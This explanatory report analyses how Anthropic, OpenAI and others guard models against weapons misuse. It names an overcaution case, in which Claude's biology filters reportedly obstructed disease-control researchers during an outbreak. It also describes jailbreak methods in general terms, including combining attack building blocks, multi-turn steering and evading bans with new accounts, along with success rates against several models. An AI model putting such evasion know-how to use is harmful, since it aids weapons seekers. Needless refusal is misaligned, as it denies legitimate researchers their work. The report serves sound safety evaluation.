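These measures are part of OpenAI's main safety argument. If the model helps with something harmful and the filters fail to block it, OpenAI expects to detect the misuse and respond before it leads to severe harm. That is more plausible for a long project than for one that needs only a single answer.

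To test enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of red teamers' conversations through its usual review. Every red teamer active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. This shows that the process works on people who attack the system openly and often. The test didn't measure how long a patient attacker with several accounts would go without being banned, or how many honest biologists the process would ban.

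Review also depends on how long a company keeps conversations. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. That helps a great deal against someone who asks fifty questions in two weeks, but less against a project that takes half a year, unless an investigator found the early requests suspicious enough to keep.

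Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes real cases of biological misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five case studies of biological research that could have contributed to weapons. Anthropic then banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The people involved were researchers who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

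"Could support" is a cautious phrase, and such work often has a peaceful explanation, so the cases are evidence that Anthropic acts on suspicious biology work, but not that it prevented five weapons from being built. The cases are also consistent with OpenAI's decision to plan for trained attackers. A scientist needs fewer answers than a novice and can more easily spot the wrong ones, so filters that spoil some answers offer less protection against scientists.

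### Finding new attacks and retraining on them

Both companies pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic turned its May 2025 programme into a permanent one on Opus 4 and encourages participants to report jailbreaks already circulating in public as well as their own. OpenAI asks selected researchers to get through a series of steps with a single strategy. It announced another biology bounty on 9 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents.

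Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations on the attack, then train a classifier on them. It calls this method jailbreak proliferation. The retrained classifier blocks similar attacks much more often and different ones somewhat more often. Anthropic aims to do this within days or weeks, depending on how serious the threat is.

OpenAI first checks that the attack can be reproduced and that the monitors missed it. To fix the problem, it may then change the monitors, change the policy they apply, or train the model further. OpenAI also searches its own traffic for jailbreaks, so it may find an attack that nobody has reported.

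The most successful attackers in OpenAI's tests came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Over four rounds of attack and repair, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven. The testers had considerable advantages because OpenAI let them read its internal policy and the monitor's reasoning, gave them models without some of the usual guardrails, and switched off individual safeguards so they could examine the others separately.

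A criminal would have none of this, so they might not have managed all seven attacks. But the result shows that the early product had several general weaknesses at once, and that skilled people kept finding more as OpenAI fixed the earlier ones.

OpenAI's other tests found less. Sixteen biosafety specialists submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three attacks that overcame some layers of defence but not all. FAR.AI warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

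OpenAI acknowledges that someone may find a new universal jailbreak after release. It considers the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks are hard to find, attackers may get banned while searching for one, and it expects to fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly. The last reason doesn't apply to attackers who keep a jailbreak secret, and only monitoring can catch them.

### Exemptions for vetted researchers

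Biologists who study dangerous organisms need some of the answers that the filters block. In 2025 Anthropic began to exempt organisations it already had a relationship with, if they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. The exemption covered only certain kinds of block, and Anthropic still monitored the users and could switch the filters back on.

Anthropic now offers two versions of the same model, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Those who want Mythos for biology apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the programme is also open to organisations whose research is held up by Opus 5.5's safeguards.

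OpenAI planned a similar programme for biodefence and the life sciences when it released ChatGPT agent. The programme would consider the applicant's security and intended use. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block weaponization. Someone who stole an approved account would therefore get more help than from an ordinary account, but not help with weaponization.

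Exemptions can also arise by accident or for convenience. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the gap lasted eleven months, from the first use of the classifiers in May 2025 to April 2026, and calls it the most serious item in the company's risk report. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, so the danger was probably lower than it would have been with the same number of public chats. Still, even a perfect classifier gives no protection where it isn't running, and a bounty on the public product would not have found this gap.

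### Drugs and explosives

The dedicated filters cover a narrow range of subjects. In May 2025, Anthropic's filters blocked only content related to biological weapons, although its capability threshold referred to all CBRN weapons and its published research had covered chemical weapons. Anthropic was considering extending the filters to other CBRN threats at the time. Its risk report from early 2026 lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which the report groups together. The filters on Fable also block high-risk cybersecurity work.

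OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in both biology and chemistry, but the filters described in its system card first check whether content concerns biology. OpenAI gave biology priority because biological weapons could do more harm. For a purely chemical question, the safeguard would apparently have been the model's general training to refuse.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, July 2025 |
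|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Dedicated filters since May 2025 | Dedicated filters |
| Chemical weapons | Among the subjects of the filters by early 2026 | No separate filter described |
| Explosives | Usage policy, refusal training, risk assessments | Usage policy and refusal training |
| Illegal drugs | Usage policy and refusal training | Usage policy and refusal training |

Neither company describes a dedicated real-time filter for illegal drugs or conventional explosives. Anthropic's usage policy has explicitly named high-yield explosives since August 2025, according to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025). Anthropic also assesses them as a high-risk subject, alongside CBRN weapons. The policy tells users what is forbidden and the assessments measure danger, but neither filters requests.

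Anthropic tests requests about illegal substances as part of its general checks on harmful content. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal substances. It did better than Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons, and Anthropic kept the strongest biological safeguards for its release.

OpenAI's general tests of the agent include a category for illicit non-violent requests, which presumably covers drugs. In that category, the agent avoided an unsafe answer 82.6% of the time on difficult conversations that resembled real traffic, compared with 93.3% for illicit violent requests. These tests measure the model without the biology filters, so they are a fair indication of how much protection other subjects get.

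Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on weapons because a single successful project could kill many people. That priority is reasonable, but it means refusal training is the main safeguard against someone trying to make illegal drugs, which may take just as many steps. Account reviews may still catch that person, since both companies' general rules forbid using their models to make illegal drugs.

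### Dangerous answers and obstructed researchers

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. ChatGPT had given answers that experts judged dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned users only afterwards.

The order of events fits the plan in OpenAI's 2025 card, in which enforcement deals with whatever the filters miss. Whether enforcement was enough depends on what help the users still needed. Somebody at the start of a long project loses the model's help with the remaining steps, at least until they open another account, but somebody who wanted to poison one person may already have had all the help they needed. A filter that first looks for biology could also let through questions about poisons, many of which have nothing to do with biology.

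The number of users is harder to interpret. Most people who ask about poisons are probably curious, frightened or writing a story, and an accurate answer doesn't show that anyone could or would act on it. But accurate answers are evidence against the claim that training and filters withhold dangerous detail, whatever the users intended.

Blocking more also hinders legitimate work. Claude's restrictions reportedly obstructed disease-control researchers during a hantavirus outbreak. They needed the information to protect people, and a delay of days could matter.

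Anthropic refuses an average of one query in 2,000, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would refuse a team working on viruses, because most queries have nothing to do with viruses.

The August 2026 revision cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, and Anthropic later reduced them again. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If the second cut came on top of the first, about 9% of the original blocks remain. By Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

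The reductions have mostly helped people outside sensitive fields such as virology, which an outbreak team would need most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August revision still barred dual-use work in virology and toxicology. Help Net Security describes Fable 5.2 as blocking most biology research.

Vetted access is the obvious remedy, since a public health agency is easy to identify and has a clear reason to ask for it. It works best for agencies that apply before an outbreak. An agency that discovers the restriction during an emergency has to wait for approval, use a weaker model or switch to another company's model. Approving public health agencies in advance would prevent much of this disruption without loosening the filters for anyone else.

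## FAR.AI's comparison of four frontier models

An attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model. System cards don't help much in judging how much the attacker would gain by switching, because each company tests its own models in its own way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which FAR.AI published in July 2026, applied the same attacks to every model. It reports 448 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

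### The attacks and the requests

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them to work with any request. The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the blocks for another 500. All the attacks are static, meaning their text doesn't change in response to the model's answers. The researchers left out adaptive methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

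FAR.AI tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information with few legitimate uses, and the other half are less technical but openly malicious. A language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was helpful and on topic and contained at least half of the harmful content listed in a rubric like those in Anthropic's bounties. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

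To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on only eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least four of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, FAR.AI tried it on all 72.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
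| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The red teamer's experience made a big difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Someone with that experience would probably need only one or two tries to find such an attack. But the expert-guided attacks rely on a small set of effective blocks, so some of the 385 jailbreaks exploit the same weaknesses, and a single repair might stop many of them.

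All four models refused nearly every request when the researchers asked without using an attack. The researchers tried each of the 360 requests ten times. Grok answered 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. The large differences between companies appeared only when the researchers attacked the models.

An attacker with a long project also benefits from having several jailbreaks. Suppose a project needs ten answers and each jailbreak works on 75% of requests. With one jailbreak, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 6%. With two that fail independently of each other, it is 52%, and with three it is 85%. In practice, jailbreaks built from the same blocks will often fail on the same requests, so the gain would be smaller.

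Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, replied that the report is not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His objection is reasonable because the test didn't check whether the answers were correct. Timm and colleagues think the gap between the models is too large for this to change the ranking. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards, while OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

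### Why biology was different

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks also found none on Grok 4.5, although they had found ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier.

The likely reason is that companies have put most of their filtering into biology. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain request, with no jailbreak, before the model began to answer. (The figures are averages over the technical and the openly malicious requests.)

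| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini evidently has a filter for biology but almost none for the other subjects, where the attacks succeeded. Protections other than a request filter can also work. OpenAI's system blocked hardly any chemical requests at this stage, yet no universal jailbreak got through, so the model's training or later checks must have stopped the attacks. The 100% for explosives suggests that Anthropic's filters covered more subjects by July 2026 than its published descriptions mention.

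Grader errors may also explain the result in biology. People checked 600 responses and found that the grader had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, which is below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be entirely random, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold in biology. Still, the test may have missed some attacks that work on most biology requests.

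This problem is less serious for Anthropic and OpenAI. The checkers read 100 responses each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes.

### What a result of zero means

A random search that finds nothing limits how common working attacks can be. Let $p$ be the share of random combinations that are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 tries satisfies

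$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of tries. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, an attacker would have to test about 330 on average to find one. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so a very large number of untested combinations could still work. The 500 expert-guided attacks don't give a similar limit, because the red teamer didn't choose them at random.

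The limit applies only to static combinations of these 67 blocks. It does not cover adaptive methods like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had already got past Anthropic's biology classifier in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Xander Davies, whose team tests safeguards with the developers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team found jailbreaks in every frontier model it examined, though finding them had become much harder.

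The test also didn't measure how often each model blocks harmless requests, so strictness alone could have produced a good score, as in Anthropic's invitation-only trial. Fable 5 still had its original biology filters in July, so its zero may not hold for the looser filters that Anthropic introduced in August.

### What the prices measure

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing each model's total API charges (fees for sending it requests from a computer program) by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This method makes a model look cheaper to break if many of its jailbreaks are near-copies of one another. An appendix therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one universal jailbreak, correcting for near-copies. Outside biology, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

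The choice of method can change a price considerably. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, while the appendix puts it at $206.

The $14,200 lower limit comes from the rule of three, converted into dollars with the appendix's method, so it is fairer to compare it with the appendix's figures. By those figures, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 69 times as much to break as Grok, and at least 24 times as much as Gemini, in every domain except biology. In biology, the search failed on all four models, so they all have the same lower limit of $14,200.

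These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They exclude the attacker's working time and the risk of a ban, which may matter more than a few hundred dollars to someone sending thousands of harmful requests.

### Cisco's tests

In the same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within five turns. Its researchers steered the conversations gradually and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Amy Chang of Cisco told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

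Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, combines this finding with an 88% success rate, but that figure comes from a separate Cisco study published in May. In that study, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 closed models in conversations where the attacker could change approach after each answer. Their requests included milder material, such as hate speech and profanity, and the study was not specifically about weapons. The 88% was the success rate against one version of Grok.

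| Company | Model in Cisco's May study | Successful multi-turn attacks | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test of a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11% | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 249 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 88% | 448 |

The two studies rank these companies in the same order, although the headlines suggest less agreement. With reasoning switched on, though, the same Grok model's rate fell to about 43%, lower than Gemini's. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products, so the rates they found for Anthropic and OpenAI are probably higher than customers would see.

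Most of the apparent conflict arises because Cisco and FAR.AI defined success differently. Cisco counted individual harmful answers, while FAR.AI required one fixed method to work on most of a domain's requests, so a model can fail Cisco's test and still pass FAR.AI's. Suppose each attack on a model has an 11% chance of success. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 69% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, but an 11% success rate is far below FAR.AI's threshold of 75%.

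The July finding shows that FAR.AI's zeros don't mean Claude and ChatGPT never give dangerous answers about biology. It also shows that static attacks can miss dangerous answers that Cisco's researchers got by responding to what the chatbot wrote. However, Digital Trends doesn't report the number of questions or attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and a novice would need much more than a few dangerous answers for a whole project.

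Cisco sells security products for AI systems and gains commercially if customers conclude that models aren't safe by themselves, which is a reason for caution about its emphasis. However, other testers have reported similar results. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got four major AI platforms to produce plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's results show chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to AI companies, but it funds its public evaluations itself and publishes the results for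 others to examine (Gray Swan, 2026).

### The weakest capable model

Someone planning a harmful project needs only one model that is both capable enough and poorly guarded. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of the armed group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks. This shows that real attackers don't limit themselves to one company, though it doesn't prove that refusals made them switch models.

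The benefit of the best-guarded model's safeguards then depends on how good the alternative is. In the N-step calculation, suppose an unguarded Claude would give a hypothetical 95% chance of success per step and a jailbroken rival 90%. Perfect safeguards on Claude would only drive the attacker to the rival. This would reduce the chance of completing ten steps from 60% to 35%, less than a twofold reduction, and of completing fifty steps from 7.7% to 0.5%, a 15-fold reduction. Strong safeguards on the best model therefore still help against a long project, but far less than they would if every capable model had them.

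Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to defend. Their developers can't monitor users, ban them or repair a weakness in copies that people already have. eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* describes a study in which the safety group Alice and the Financial Times used a free tool to remove models' refusals. The tool's creator claims it works on more than 3,500 models.

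FAR.AI's own method is evidence of how capable open-weight models have become. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write most of the test requests and the answers behind the grading rubrics. Outside experts reviewed only the technical requests, so it is uncertain how many of the answers were correct. But if most were, an attacker with enough computing power could get much of this help without jailbreaking any company's service. Safeguards on closed models would then deny that attacker only the help that closed models can give better than open-weight ones.

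The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, including less guarded models. This reflects the attacker's real choices, but it also means that one company's poor safeguards can make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less serious.

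### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which is meant to strengthen the least protected models. Under the standard, developers should ensure that no one can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks by using a known or easily found combination of the common attacks. Timm and colleagues consider this achievable because other companies already use the necessary defences. Models that fail the standard are behind the state of the art, and even those that pass may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

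The developer may choose how to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues recommend combining several layers of defence:

- filters on requests and answers that also take earlier messages into account
- monitors that read the model's reasoning before the user gets an answer
- probes that read its internal activations
- training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions
- tests with combinations of attacks instead of one attack at a time

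Anthropic and OpenAI developed their layered defences over more than a year. A company that starts now can copy published methods, but it will still need time to test and repair its own system.

The standard is voluntary, although FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services. A company could also meet it without becoming much safer. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted report so they could fix the weaknesses. A developer that trained its filters on those attacks might do well in the next edition but remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. New building blocks in each edition would make it harder to do well this way, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

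The standard can achieve much less for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own computers can leave out any filters and monitors the developer released with it.

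## A safety case that counts the attacker's time

Timm and colleagues compared companies by the price of a jailbreak, but that price doesn't show whether any company's models are safe enough to release. Somebody who expects to spend half a year on a weapon might consider $14,200 a minor expense. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says developers need a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk.

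Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at AISI, proposed such a measure in May 2025. They estimate how much longer a harmful project takes because of the safeguards, and how many attackers would give up as a result. They present this as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer defends three main claims:

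- The assistant can add seriously to the risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- While the developer keeps the safeguards running and follows its procedures, the expected harm that the assistant adds along that route stays below a set threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Most of the effort goes into supporting the second claim.

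### Measuring the delay

Specialists first list harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need at each stage of the project. The people who build the safeguards don't see the list. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered in any order, using the internet, other AI models and jailbreaks bought on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). Each red teamer's results form a curve of the number of requests answered against time spent.

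If the developer banned red teamers whenever it caught them, the red teamers would spend much of their time opening accounts and the results would be erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that the team can't legally try.

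Suppose a new account takes three days to get and the developer bans an attacker after every ten requests. Someone who needs fifty answers must then replace four accounts, which adds twelve days.

The test also has to adjust the timing of repairs. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, before the first repair, but a real attacker has to do laboratory work between questions. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three successful requests if that comes sooner than 24 hours. The example assumes that experts have judged that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. That limit may be too low, because novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues sent an average of 23 prompts a day, although many were presumably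 follow-ups.

When jailbreaks are rare, the developer gets few chances to test its repairs. To get more, it can write several variations of each jailbreak and give each variation to a different red teamer to see how long it keeps working.

### From delay to expected harm

The next step, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts the delay into harm per year. It uses these quantities:

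- **$a$** is the expected number of attempts per year.
- **$D$** is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- **$T$** is the time an attacker is willing to invest, and $f_T(t)$ is its probability density, which describes how common each length of time is.
- **$p_{\text{none}}(t)$**, **$p_{\text{pre}}(t)$** and **$p_{\text{post}}(t)$** are the chances of success after $t$ days with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one.
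- **$Q$** is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant.
- **$E(r)$** is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, including the time lost to bans. It varies from one attacker to another.

The risk with no assistant and the risk with a guarded one are

$$R_{\text{none}} = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

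The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$, the extra harm per year from releasing the guarded assistant.

The first formula corrects an error in the paper, which prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ where $p_{\text{none}}$ belongs. With the printed version, the developer would subtract the risk of an unguarded assistant from that of a guarded one. The result could never be above zero, so every model would seem safe.

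The safeguards enter through one more equation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

An attacker who faces safeguards eventually gets every answer and reaches the same chance of success as one who faces none, but $E(r)$ days later. In the N-step model, by contrast, safeguards spoil some of the answers.

Suppose a project needs 50 requests and the attacker makes five a day, so it takes 10 days without safeguards. This is shorter than the projects Clymer and colleagues have in mind, since they count only attempts longer than two weeks. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the project takes 50 days, and without any assistant it takes 90. Suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year, that an attacker who finishes has a 5% chance of success, and that each success kills 100 people. Attackers persist for 30 days on average, and the share who last at least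 $t$ days is $e^{-t/30}$.

| Assistant | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5% | 5 |
| Without safeguards | 10 | 72% | 72 |
| With safeguards | 50 | 19% | 19 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 67 deaths a year to 14. If the threshold were ten, the developer could not release the model until evasion took about 47 days instead of 40.

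The shape of the distribution matters as much as the average. In each row of the next table, attackers persist for 30 days on average.

| How long attackers persist | Finish with no evasion | Finish with 40 days of evasion | Finish with 120 days of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline, as above | 72% | 19% | 1.3% |
| All give up after 30 days | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% give up after 12 days, 10% after 192 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

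In the last row, tripling the evasion time achieves nothing because the remaining attackers are fanatics. Anyone willing to build a weapon of mass destruction may well be unusually persistent, so a developer should not assume that the first two rows are more realistic.

The formula also gives a wrong answer when safeguards are very strong. If evading them takes 100 days, a project using the assistant takes 110 days and the expected deaths fall to 2.6 a year, fewer than with no assistant at all. This is because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long it takes. A sensible attacker would give up on the assistant and take the 90-day route, so the developer should treat a negative uplift as zero.

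### One universal jailbreak or fifty separate ones

$E(r)$ grows with every question if each needs a separate jailbreak, but a universal jailbreak takes nearly all of its time at the start, so $E(r)$ grows little after that.

The following figures leave out bans and repairs. They assume that a separate jailbreak takes 0.8 days, and that a universal one takes 20 days to discover or 0.1 days to copy, plus 0.01 days per use.

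| Requests | Separate jailbreaks | Universal jailbreak, discovered | Universal jailbreak, copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 days | 20 days | 0.1 days |
| 10 | 8 days | 20.1 days | 0.2 days |
| 50 | 40 days | 20.5 days | 0.6 days |
| 100 | 80 days | 21 days | 1.1 days |

An attacker who needs fewer than about 25 answers has no reason to search for a universal jailbreak. For the fifty-request project, 19% of attackers would last long enough to finish if they used separate jailbreaks, 36% if they had to discover a universal one, and 70% if they could copy a universal one. Without safeguards, 72% would finish, so a published universal jailbreak removes nearly all of the protection.

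According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company aims to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a great deal of resources to produce. With a narrow jailbreak, the attacker has to do more work for each new question. The other kind takes a lot of work up front, but only for the person who discovers it. The company therefore also relies on monitoring to shut down successful attacks, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

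Bans can slow down even an attacker who uses a copied jailbreak. With a ban after every ten requests and three days to replace an account, that attacker spends 12.6 days on evasion instead of 0.6, and the share of attackers who finish falls from 70% to 47%. This works only if the provider notices the requests, and a jailbreak that gets past the filters may also get past the checks used to trigger bans.

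A developer can also try to buy jailbreaks before attackers do. The hypothetical developer buys any jailbreak that black markets offer for less than a novice might pay. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. That is more than the novice's entire budget in the safety case. However, a criminal can sell the same jailbreak to several buyers.

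### How long the developer has to respond

Safeguards that pass a test before release may fail later, when far more people attack them. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Simulated attackers start at random times. Once the jailbreak appears, each attacker's chance of success rises from its current level as fast as it would with an unguarded model.

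An attacker still needs time to finish the project, so the risk doesn't jump immediately. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The hypothetical developer commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within one month of seeing that the risk will become too high. That leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak.

The three-month figure comes from the example settings, so it isn't evidence about any real model. In the fifty-request project, an attacker with a copied jailbreak would need less than eleven days, and one who already had half the answers would need about five days. A response that took one month would be far too slow to stop either attacker.

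The simulation has two further problems, which have opposite effects on its estimate of risk. The published pseudo-code counts earlier progress twice. If an attacker had a 10% chance of success before the jailbreak and has since reached 30%, the code adds the two and returns 40%. If the simulation worked this way, it overstated the risk, and correcting it would make the three months longer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, but news of a working method could attract more of them.

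An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of real response times. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

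So a developer can withdraw a model almost at once and repair a known weakness within three weeks, at least when a government insists. It may be less willing to do so on its own. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people use. That is reasonable for a narrow jailbreak, but withdrawing a model because of a universal jailbreak would be just as expensive, and the safety case depends on the developer's willingness to do it.

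Noticing the jailbreak may be harder than fixing it. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that attackers may keep jailbreaks in reserve until more capable models arrive. A jailbreak doesn't appear in the developer's logs until somebody uses it, and by then the project may also take less time, because the newer model can do more of the work.

### Weak points in the argument

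Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' persistence, and they have few real cases to compare their estimates with. Cautious estimates help, but the researchers warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and burdens companies needlessly.

Evasion time is easier to measure, but the result can quickly go out of date. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the people in its bounty programmes. The system matched or beat the best human entry on all eight questions against each of three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes took weeks to months.

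If similar tools cut the time spent on evasion in the fifty-request project from 40 days to two, the share of attackers who last long enough would rise from 19% to 67%. Anthropic has not yet published the details, and an outsider might find such a system hard to build. But the safety case requires red teamers to have at least the same resources as attackers, so a developer can't leave such tools out of its tests.

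The safety case also covers only novices, although the biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved researchers. A developer could repeat the calculation with different curves for scientists, but would probably find that the same safeguards delay them much less.

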